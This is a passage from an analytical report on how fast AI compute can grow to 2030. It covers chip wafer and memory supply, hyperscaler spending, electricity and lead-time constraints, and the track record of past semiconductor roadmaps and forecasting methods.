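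Then the main AI chips all moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 use it, and so do many of the processors and networking chips around them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis estimate, puts AI's share of N3 wafers at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space that the machines need. A new factory takes two to three years to build, and Chiam and colleagues expect shortages to last about two years. A rougher estimate, in Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami*, puts demand for leading-edge wafers at 110–120% of capacity.

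Dean mistakenly treated the 3-nanometre (N3) and 5-nanometre lines as one pool. Across both, AI's share is probably still below the 40% that Dean allowed for 2027. Phones account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and phones and CPUs (general-purpose processors) together take about 40% of N3 output. N3 output is therefore at least 1.1 million wafers, of which AI takes at least 650,000. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI used 400,000 wafers in 2025, nearly all from the 5-nanometre lines. If AI still uses that many on top of its N3 wafers, and total supply across both lines has grown 15% to about 3.85 million, AI's share is at least 27%. It is about 36% if CPUs take a third of the N3 wafers not used by AI. A fair estimate is 30%, though part of the increase from 12% in 2025 comes from counting the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI's figure leaves out.

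### The one-time gain from phones and PCs

When TSMC gives AI companies wafers that it would have sold to phone makers, AI chip production rises without any new factory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the phone makers' N3 wafers in 2026 would yield about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and moving 25% would yield about 700,000. At six H100e each, 700,000 Rubins equal 4.2 million H100e, about a sixth of what Dean expected the whole industry to make in 2026. The extra chips would also need enough memory and packaging.

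The area of AI chips produced is total wafer output multiplied by AI's share of it, so once that share stops rising, the area grows only as fast as output. If AI takes 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, switching the rest to AI can add at most 16% more AI chip area. Further growth then depends on new factories.

Patel thinks this point has already arrived, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Patel's colleagues think there is more room, because higher memory prices are making phones more expensive and they expect weak phone sales to free up wafers. AI companies could also extend the gain by following phone makers to TSMC's new 2-nanometre process later, or by continuing to use 5-nanometre lines, where they have a much smaller share. By Dean's figures, though, a chip of the same size made on the 5-nanometre lines would have about 60% of the performance.

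The rise in AI's share will depend partly on TSMC's preferences. TSMC earns more on AI chips than on phone chips, but Patel says it prefers to supply CPU makers first because their demand is steadier. When Google suddenly asked for more TPUs in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

Advanced packaging was the scarcest step in 2023 and 2024, and its capacity has since grown faster than that of any other step. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, could handle about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Capacity grew 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025, close to the doubling that Dean expected before allowing for harder manufacturing. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues saw the shortage easing. TSMC now plans its packaging around the N3 wafers it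 can make, and chip designers can send work to other packaging firms or to Intel. In I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows*, an analyst forecasts that packaging for AI data-centre chips will grow 45.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. Packaging lines are also simpler to build than wafer factories, so packaging can probably keep up.

Memory is more likely to hold AI chips back. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the newest version, HBM4. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 but between a fifth and a quarter of DRAM wafers, or slightly more. Newer AI chips also use more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips,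 and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin, so the same number of memory wafers will supply fewer chips.

Memory makers can also take wafers from phones and PCs, but a wafer used for HBM yields only a third or a quarter as many bits as one used for ordinary memory. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, they would free up ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would make only enough HBM to meet about 20–27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall by only 10–15%, and believe memory makers have already planned for it.

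Memory makers also have less reason now to switch production to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, but the shortage has raised ordinary memory prices enough to erase that advantage, at least for 2026. AI chip designers will probably have to pay more for their 2027 HBM supplies. New memory factories are short of cleanroom space, as TSMC's are, so offering a higher price is the main way to get more HBM quickly.

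### How much chip output can grow by 2030

Wafers became scarce sooner than Dean expected, but growth in the compute sold each quarter hasn't clearly slowed from its recent 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin sales begin. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) described memory and logic chips as possibly the main constraint in 2027–28, with data centres and power as larger constraints until then. That is at most a year earlier than Dean's date.

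Dean's figure for growth in chip output after 2027, about 1.25× a year, is close to the growth in the number of EUV machines, so it is a reasonable estimate for total leading-edge capacity. It is too low for AI chips as long as AI's share of that capacity keeps rising.

As a central case, suppose that from 2026 to 2030 leading-edge capacity grows 1.2× a year, AI's share of it rises from 30% to 60%, performance per area improves 1.35× a year, and packaging and memory keep pace. The world would then make 14 times as much AI compute in 2030 as in 2026, which is growth of 1.93× a year. The table changes one assumption at a time to give a range.

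| Assumption | Values tried | Growth a year | Increase from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers in 2030 | 30% to 90% | 1.62× to 2.13× | 7× to 21× |
| Performance per area | 1.25× to 1.45× a year | 1.78× to 2.07× | 10× to 18× |
| Leading-edge capacity | 1.15× to 1.30× a year | 1.85× to 2.09× | 12× to 19× |

If errors in the three assumptions are independent, chip-side growth is probably between 1.6× and 2.2× a year. Matching the recent rate of 2.5× would require all three to be at or slightly beyond their most favourable values. AI's share of wafers matters most. Raising it from its lowest to its highest value triples compute production in 2030, compared with a 1.8-fold increase for performance per area and a 1.6-fold increase for capacity.

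Patel's ceiling is only a partial check, because its inputs come from the same firm as the wafer estimates. SemiAnalysis expects companies to add about 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. If 60% of EUV machines made AI chips in 2030, they could produce enough for 120 gigawatts a year, which implies growth of 1.34× a year from 2027. If performance per watt also improved 1.4× a year, compute production would grow 1.9× a year.

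Growth will probably be uneven. If AI's share reaches 60% by the end of 2028 and then stops, the compute made each year grows 2.3× a year for two years and 1.6× a year after that. Chip sales in 2028 would show almost no sign of the coming slowdown.

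## How far can money and electricity carry compute growth?

Chip factories could probably increase their output of AI compute about 1.9× a year until 2030, but buyers must also pay for the chips, and data centres need electricity to run them. The money is easier to measure than the electricity because most of it comes from a few companies that publish their accounts.

### What the largest companies spend

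Hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest fleets of data centres, pay for most of the AI build-out. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* measures capital expenditure (capex) by adding up cash purchases and new finance leases (a way of buying equipment on credit) from the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capex has grown 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. On that trend they would spend $770 billion in 2026. The trend held in the first quarter, when they spent $156.1 billion, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

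Spending has since accelerated. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts third-quarter spending by the same companies, excluding Oracle, at $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion.

The companies have only hinted at their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies, and its total is what another year of 70% growth would give.

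After 2027 the forecasts diverge. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect $1.1 trillion in 2027 and only $1.2 trillion in 2030. The 70% trend would reach $6.4 trillion in 2030, more than five times as much. Quinn's *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion* reports a forecast between the two from the research firm Dell'Oro, with worldwide data-centre capex rising from almost $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, or about 14% a year.

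The flat consensus is weak evidence of a plateau. Companies give no guidance that far ahead, and in early 2026 analysts' forecasts for that year were also below the trend. But the 70% trend began when AI was a small part of these companies' budgets, and it can't continue for long at this scale.

### What capex leaves out, and what it wrongly includes

Capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI compute. Only about 65% of Amazon's third-quarter capex went to its cloud business, and the company also builds warehouses. At Alphabet, 35% of technical infrastructure investment went to data centres, which can last up to 40 years, and the rest went to servers and networking equipment. Some of the money buys leases and power contracts for later years (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026), so it adds no compute now.

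The capex totals also leave out some spending. For example, Meta will invest 20% of the $41 billion that two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Companies also define capex differently on their earnings calls, where some include finance leases and others don't, so Epoch AI used their filings instead.

Higher prices can make capex grow faster than compute. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips have more memory, which explains some of the rise, but memory has also become more expensive.

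### How much of the economy, and of company profits

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected global AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Goldman Sachs also puts the figure at about $1 trillion, with just under $600 billion spent in the United States.

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) compares the AI boom with earlier ones. Hyperscaler capex rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and analysts expect it to be about 3% in each year from 2027 to 2029. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% in 2000 and then collapsed, while housing investment reached 6.6% in 2005.

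These percentages compare worldwide spending by US companies with the US economy alone. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only investment inside the country, and only computer purchases above their earlier trend. By that measure, AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The spending is therefore a smaller burden on the US economy than the 3% figure suggests, though it is a heavy one for the companies.

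Alphabet's capex of $51.4 billion in the third quarter exceeded its operating income of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta's capex of $34.9 billion was 2.7 times its operating income of $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Operating income deducts part of the cost of equipment bought in earlier years, so operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, is a better guide to what a company can afford.

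For the five largest hyperscalers, cash flow has grown about 23% a year since 2023 and capex about 70%. Epoch AI calculated that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if these trends continued. Starting the fit at a different date moves the crossing one quarter earlier or later. When each company's trends are fitted separately, Alphabet's capex would overtake its cash flow in early 2027, and Meta's would do so in the third quarter of 2027.

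Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). A fine and the cost of TPU systems built for sale account for some of the shortfall. Amazon and Meta also spent more cash than they took in. Amazon reported that its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Over the year to September 2026, it was minus $42.4 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

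Companies can spend more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. It had already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to rely more on debt, leases and guarantees.

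The need for outside money would grow quickly if the trends continued. Capex would equal cash flow in late 2026, then rise to 1.4 times cash flow a year later and 1.9 times by late 2028. The companies would then have to find almost half of their capex elsewhere, or roughly $1 trillion a year. All five were profitable when Epoch AI made its calculation, so lenders have reason to keep lending, but growth would depend on their confidence more than it did in 2024. Investors are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported third-quarter revenue and earnings below expectations, even though cloud revenue had doubled.

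### What fourfold growth would cost

Epoch AI warns that 4× annual growth in compute would require capex to more than double every year. The required growth in capex is the growth factor of new compute divided by that of compute per dollar. Compute per dollar has recently grown about 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, so capex would have to grow 4/1.45, or about 2.8×, each year. At the older rate of 30%, it would have to grow 3.1×, so "more than double" is a cautious estimate. The table starts from $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027 and uses the 45% rate.

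| Growth in new compute a year | Capex growth needed a year | AI capex in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.76× | $21 trillion |
| 3× | 2.07× | $8.9 trillion |
| 2.5× | 1.72× | $5.1 trillion |
| 1.93× (the central case for chip supply) | 1.33× | $2.4 trillion |
| 1.45× | none | $1 trillion |

In the top row, capex ends at nearly a fifth of today's world output. In the first year, it would rise from about 3% of US GDP to more than 8%, a larger share than housing investment reached at the peak of the housing boom. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

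The lower rows help show whether money or chips would limit growth. Chip factories could support compute growth of about 1.93× a year, but buying that many chips would require capex to grow by a third annually. If capex stays flat after 2027, as in the analyst consensus, buyers could afford only 1.45× a year, so money would limit growth. If capex kept growing 70% a year, they could afford 2.5×, and chip supply would be the limit. A forecaster who expects compute growth near 2× a year is therefore assuming that analysts are too pessimistic about spending after 2027, or that chips will get cheaper faster than they have.

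### When more money raises prices

That last possibility matters because the price of compute depends on how much buyers spend on it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, sellers can't supply more at any price, and any extra spending only raises the price.

Suppose that buyers multiply their spending by M and that the elasticity of supply is a constant ε. Spending is price times quantity, so

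quantity grows by M^(ε/(1+ε)), and price grows by M^(1/(1+ε)).

The table shows the effect of doubling spending, beyond any growth that sellers had already planned for.

| Elasticity of supply | Compute supplied | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 2.00× |
| 0.25 | 1.15× | 1.74× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| 4 | 1.74× | 1.15× |

This happened in the market for rented chips in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, had risen about 30%. Rental prices for a given chip normally fall as better ones arrive. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. It estimates that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year and the supply 3–4×, although the two are hard to compare.

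Data-centre owners could not respond quickly, because their chips were already running and new ones take months or years to order, make and install. A developer that wanted more compute that spring had to outbid someone else. If the rush raised total rental spending by 50%, a 30% price rise means buyers got only about 15% more compute. The elasticity would be roughly 0.5.

Individual developers can do better than this. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If it paid 30% more per chip-hour, the money would buy only 2.3 times as many chip-hours. But developers sign many contracts in advance, and new chips do more work per hour than old ones. Epoch AI still expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold. Much of the price rise therefore falls on smaller buyers and latecomers, which helps raise the leading developers' share of compute.

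The effect also works in reverse. With an elasticity of 0.25, halving total spending would cut the compute supplied by only 13%, because chip sellers would lower their prices to keep factories busy. Nvidia's margins are high enough to allow this. A fall in investment would therefore reduce compute less in its first year than the capex figures suggest. Over several years the elasticity is higher, since manufacturers build more factories when prices are high and cancel them when prices are low. Models that convert dollars into compute at a fixed trend price overstate how much compute a sudden rise in spending will buy and how much a sudden fall will take away.

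### How much electricity AI uses and will need

In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Around the same time, Epoch AI compared AI's power capacity to New York State's peak demand of roughly 30 gigawatts. The lower figure probably covers only the chips, while the higher one covers whole data centres, including cooling and other server parts.

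Leading developers plan to expand their power capacity several times over, but OpenAI's plans point to slower growth in 2027 than in 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and an OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4. Outside forecasters expected each to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.0 to 2.4 times in 2027, after nearly tripling in 2026. If chips do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, its compute would grow about 3× in 2027, down from 4× in 2026.

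Across the industry, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026 and forecast that companies will finish 43 to 50 gigawatts in 2027. Fifty gigawatts is about the total capacity of all the data centres, of every kind, that the world had built up to 2024.

### Where power projects get delayed

A data centre can get its electricity from the public grid or from its own generators, and both routes involve long waits. US power plants that started up in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. Grid connections also need large transformers to change the voltage, and these take more than a year to make, according to Scenarica's *The Crossover* (2026), a commentary for investors. On-site generation often relies on gas turbines, and by 2025 the makers of the largest turbines were taking orders for delivery near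 the end of the decade. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells are quicker to get but usually cost more to run.

Power is one of several sources of delay. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an October industry forum also named construction speed, immature technology and funding. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe worker shortages and late suppliers, and say they correct for developers' optimistic schedules.

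Scenarica gave a 25% chance that the build-out would slow because suppliers couldn't deliver. Its proposed sign of this was a hyperscaler lowering its capex guidance in the second half of 2026 and blaming late infrastructure rather than weak demand. Microsoft did so in October, when it cut its 2026 figure from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. The cut was only 3%, so the delays were small, at least for Microsoft.

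### Is power or chip supply the limit?

Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most. In *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, an analysis for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Yu (2026) argued in June that power was the main shortage because the electricity exists but may not arrive when a data centre needs it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think the shortage may move to chips in 2027–28.

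Part of the disagreement is about dates, because SemiAnalysis also ranked power and data centres first until then. The rest is about how much of the planned capacity companies will finish on time. The investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 gigawatts in 2027, but called this a hunch. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues respond with a list of 40 campuses due in 2027 that are already at an advanced stage, most of them more than half finished. These total over 24 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis tracks hundreds of other sites at a similar stage.

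That makes 25 gigawatts look too low unless construction delays become much longer than they have been so far. The upper end of SemiAnalysis's range is less secure. To finish 50 gigawatts in 2027, builders would have to complete about five-sixths of everything now under construction within about 14 months. SemiAnalysis also sells the data behind the forecast.

Two rough calculations suggest that even the lower number would be enough to power the chips available in 2027. At Patel's $50 billion a gigawatt, S&P Global Ratings' $1.3 trillion would pay for 26 gigawatts. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers a gigawatt, there would be enough wafers for about 20 gigawatts if N3 output grows 15% in 2027 and AI takes 86% of it. Chips from older lines would add some more.

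Both calculations are rough, because hyperscalers are not the only buyers, some of their money goes on things other than AI, and not every new data centre will hold AI chips. But if companies finish 43 to 50 gigawatts, a good part of that capacity would have to sit idle until chips arrive or be used for other work. SemiAnalysis's prediction that the shortage will move to chips then follows almost directly from its own forecast for data centres.

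The same arithmetic gives an idea of when power could become the tighter limit again. Suppose that AI chips needing 25 gigawatts go into service in 2027, new compute then grows 1.93× a year, and compute per watt improves 1.4× a year. New chips would need 34 gigawatts in 2028, 48 in 2029 and 66 in 2030. If companies kept building only 50 gigawatts of power capacity a year, supply would keep up through 2029. If compute per watt improved 1.22× a year, as Dean projected, demand would exceed supply a year sooner, in 2029.

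### Why bigger projects take longer

Delays also affect how fast investment can grow. In 2025 Edelman and Ho, two researchers at Epoch AI, argued that compute growth would slow because each larger project takes longer to build. They reasoned that because nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment in compute would return, investors prefer to scale up perhaps tenfold, release a product and see what it earns before deciding on the next step. The longer each step takes to build, the longer investors wait for that information.

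The lead time grows because a larger project runs into a new kind of obstacle:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
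| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho summarise the growth in lead times as one extra year for each tenfold increase in compute. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but growing lead times would delay this to about 2035.

A delay of one year per tenfold increase sounds as if it should cost two years, since $15 billion is a little less than two factors of ten from $1 trillion. The delay is longer because it applies at every step. A simple rule comes close to the published dates. Let T be the number of years that the trend alone would take, g the growth in orders of magnitude a year, and d the extra years per tenfold increase. A step that used to take one year takes 1 + d years once compute is ten times larger, and the total is

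T + d × g × T² / 2

With T = 5.3, g = 0.34 and d = 1, that is 10.2 years. Because of the squared term, lead times delay distant milestones far more than near ones. They also slow growth gradually. The rule lowers annual growth only from 2.2× to 2.0× in the first year, but growth is down to 1.3× by the time the cluster is worth a trillion dollars.

Edelman and Ho list several ways they could be wrong. Benchmarks might improve enough to show investors the value of a model before its release. Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, a government could treat AI as a wartime project, and robots might speed up construction. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that there is little evidence on how much extra money shortens a project,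 and say the effect could be as small as four extra months per tenfold increase. Their argument covers a developer's total stock of compute, but training runs could grow faster than that stock for a year or two.

### The lead-time argument a year later

So far, growth in compute spending has sped up. OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026, well above the 2.2× in Edelman and Ho's calculation. Anthropic's compute spending reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year, though projects of this kind should have been slowing down.

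This evidence casts more doubt on the argument's starting point than on its logic. One year is too short to detect a slowdown that would have cut growth by only a tenth. But the date depends heavily on the growth rate. If OpenAI's compute has grown in proportion to its spending, which rose from an annual rate of $13 billion in mid 2025 to $50 billion in 2026, the $15 billion cluster had become one worth about $58 billion by mid 2026.

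| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Years to $1 trillion, from mid 2025 at 2.2× a year | Years to $1 trillion, from mid 2026 at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 months | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 months | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The newer figures bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about late 2030, even with the full year of extra lead time. The delay caused by lead times falls from almost five years to less than two. OpenAI's power plans imply an even earlier date. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys 20 gigawatts, and the company expects to have more than half of that in 2027. Even if those plans slipped by several years, OpenAI would still be ahead of the 2035 date.

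The assumption that investors go one step at a time has also held up badly. Companies have signed contracts for years ahead without waiting to see what the current data centres earn. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies signed nearly $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Spread over five years, though, Alphabet's commitments come to about $215 billion a year, roughly its current capex, so they make a sharp cut in spending unlikely but do little to guarantee growth.

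Lead times still limit how soon a change of plan can affect compute. If a developer decided in early 2027 to expand far beyond current plans, it could rent or buy existing chips within months, at a higher price. A new data centre would open in 2028 or 2029. By Edelman and Ho's estimates, an upgraded factory would produce its first chips in early 2029, and a new one in 2031 or later.

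## How wrong have past chip and compute forecasts been?

Chipmakers' own roadmaps are the longest record of input-by-input forecasts for the industry, and most of the dates they forecast have now passed. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published the first roadmap in 1993. Industry groups from five regions later produced it together as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose last edition came out in 2015. A typical edition looked about fifteen years ahead and forecast transistor size, clock speed, power use and the machines that factories would need.

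### Clock speed

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions of steps a second). Until the early 2000s, faster clocks were one of the main reasons computers improved. The 2001 roadmap (table reproduced in Kahng 2002) projected that clock speeds would quadruple between 2001 and 2007, then grow about 17% a year until 2016. Mainstream processors reached 3–4 GHz in the mid 2000s and stayed there.

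| Year | 2001 roadmap | Outcome | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3–4 GHz | about 2× |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3–4 GHz | about 3× |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 3–4 GHz | about 5× |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 3–4 GHz | about 8× |

The roadmap's short-range figures did much better. It expected 3.1 GHz in 2003, and Intel sold a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 that year.

Heat limited how fast chips could run. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. As long as smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, designers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Then leakage, the current that escapes through transistors when they are switched off, stopped the voltage from falling. Running a chip faster also takes a higher voltage, so power rises with roughly the cube of the clock speed. Two processors at 80% speed can therefore do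 1.6 times the work of one at full speed for about the same power. Designers switched to putting several slower processors on one chip, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) named power as the limit on the speed of a single processor.

The roadmap's editors lowered their clock speed forecasts in stages. The 2005 edition still forecast growth of 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to 8% to keep chips within about 200 watts, and the 2013 edition cut it to 4%. But clock speeds had levelled off around 2006, according to *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016), which adds that the editors changed their predictions several times to match what was happening.

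Part of the error came from mixing forecasts with targets. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* describes the historic 17% annual gain in transistor speed as that edition's key target, and the whole-chip figures depended partly on it. The roadmap's purpose was to tell suppliers what the industry would need if the trend continued. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes the excess optimism to counting on solutions long before anyone had developed them. The roadmap's 2001 edition openly marked in red the items with no known manufacturable solution, most of which were due within five years.

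Company plans today have the same weakness. SK Hynix's projection of 1.6× growth in memory output and ASML's plan to raise capacity by 30% are each partly a forecast and partly a goal.

### Machines that came late and wafers that never came

In the late 1990s, a group of chipmakers led by Intel hoped to have EUV lithography machines in factories around the middle of the 2000s. Samsung and TSMC did not begin volume production with them until 2018 and 2019, more than ten years late.

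The other change was to larger wafers, which hold more chips and so lower the cost of each. The 1993 roadmap forecast wafers up to 400 mm across by 2007, according to *Looking to the Future*, an article on the final edition. Later the industry chose 450 mm as the next size, and in 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC set 2012 as the target for pilot production. Factories still use 300 mm wafers, which they introduced around 2001.

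These failures had different causes. EUV was technically hard because its light source was too weak for years. The 450 mm wafer failed mostly for commercial reasons, since equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a handful of customers. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013) states that its assessment disregards commercial considerations about individual products and equipment. A forecaster who had modelled spending separately might have noticed that no one wanted to fund the change.

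### Transistors kept to the trend

None of this stopped transistors from getting smaller and more numerous. The 1993 roadmap expected up to 20 million logic gates on a chip by 2007, or about 80 million transistors at four per simple gate. Nvidia's largest graphics chips that year had roughly 700 million, almost nine times as many, even though factories used smaller wafers than the roadmap had expected and had no EUV machines.

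Factories managed without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, each time printing part of the pattern. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process worked this way. The method costs more and takes longer, but it kept the trend going until EUV machines were ready.

The last roadmap was too pessimistic. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) gives the roadmap's dates as 2019 for the 8/7-nanometre generation, 2021 for 6/5, 2024 for 4/3 and 2030 for 2/1.5. TSMC started volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025. Process names are now marketing labels, which explains part of that lead, but the roadmap's dates were certainly not too early.

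Forecasts of total performance are harder to grade because the error depends on the chip and the arithmetic precision used for comparison. *The Technology Roadmap* (Kahng, 2010), a lecture by a chip-design professor, quotes a forecast from the roadmap's 2007 edition that a single chip for stationary consumer devices would perform 220 trillion operations a second by 2022. Sony's PlayStation 5, from 2020, performs about 10 trillion operations a second in the 32-bit arithmetic used for graphics, so the forecast was about twenty times too high. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 67 trillion at 32 bits and 1,000 trillion at 16 bits. Compared with the H100, the forecast was about three times too high at 32 bits and more than four times too low at 16 bits.

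This freedom to choose the measure makes long trends look steadier than they were. The 2016 article on figures of merit describes how Moore's law first referred to the number of components on a chip, then to transistor size and speed, and changed again when parallel designs took over. It compares four such measures with computers built from 1946 to 2016 and finds that actual progress eventually diverged from all four.

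The 2000s are still a reason for caution about ceilings like Patel's, which is based on the number of EUV machines. A shortage of one type of machine made chips more expensive then but did not stop progress, because engineers could use a worse method instead. Today's 3-nanometre wafers need about 20 EUV passes each, far more than anyone could replace cheaply, so this ceiling is harder to get around than the one in 2010. But chipmakers would probably find a way to replace a few of those passes if AI companies paid enough.

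### Do inputs improve a forecast?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted a rule to the data up to then, forecast the later costs and measured the error.

They compared six rules:

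- Moore's law, in its general form: cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law: cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles.
- Wright's law with a one-year delay.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on how much factories make in the current year.
- A combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.
- A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The combined rules did worse at long range. The one that joined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but made large and erratic forecast errors, a typical sign of overfitting, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

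Moore's law is a trend over time, while Wright's law uses production as an input. The small advantage for Wright's law is less impressive because the test supplied the actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for 51 technologies with a different statistical model. It also assumed that future production was known, and the two rules again performed about equally well.

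Their explanation is that production usually grows at a steady rate. If it rises by the same percentage every year, a rule based on production and a rule based on time give identical forecasts, so an input adds information only when its growth changes. In Lafond and colleagues' formula for the error, the part that comes from a badly estimated trend shrinks to a quarter if production later grows half as fast as it did in the past.

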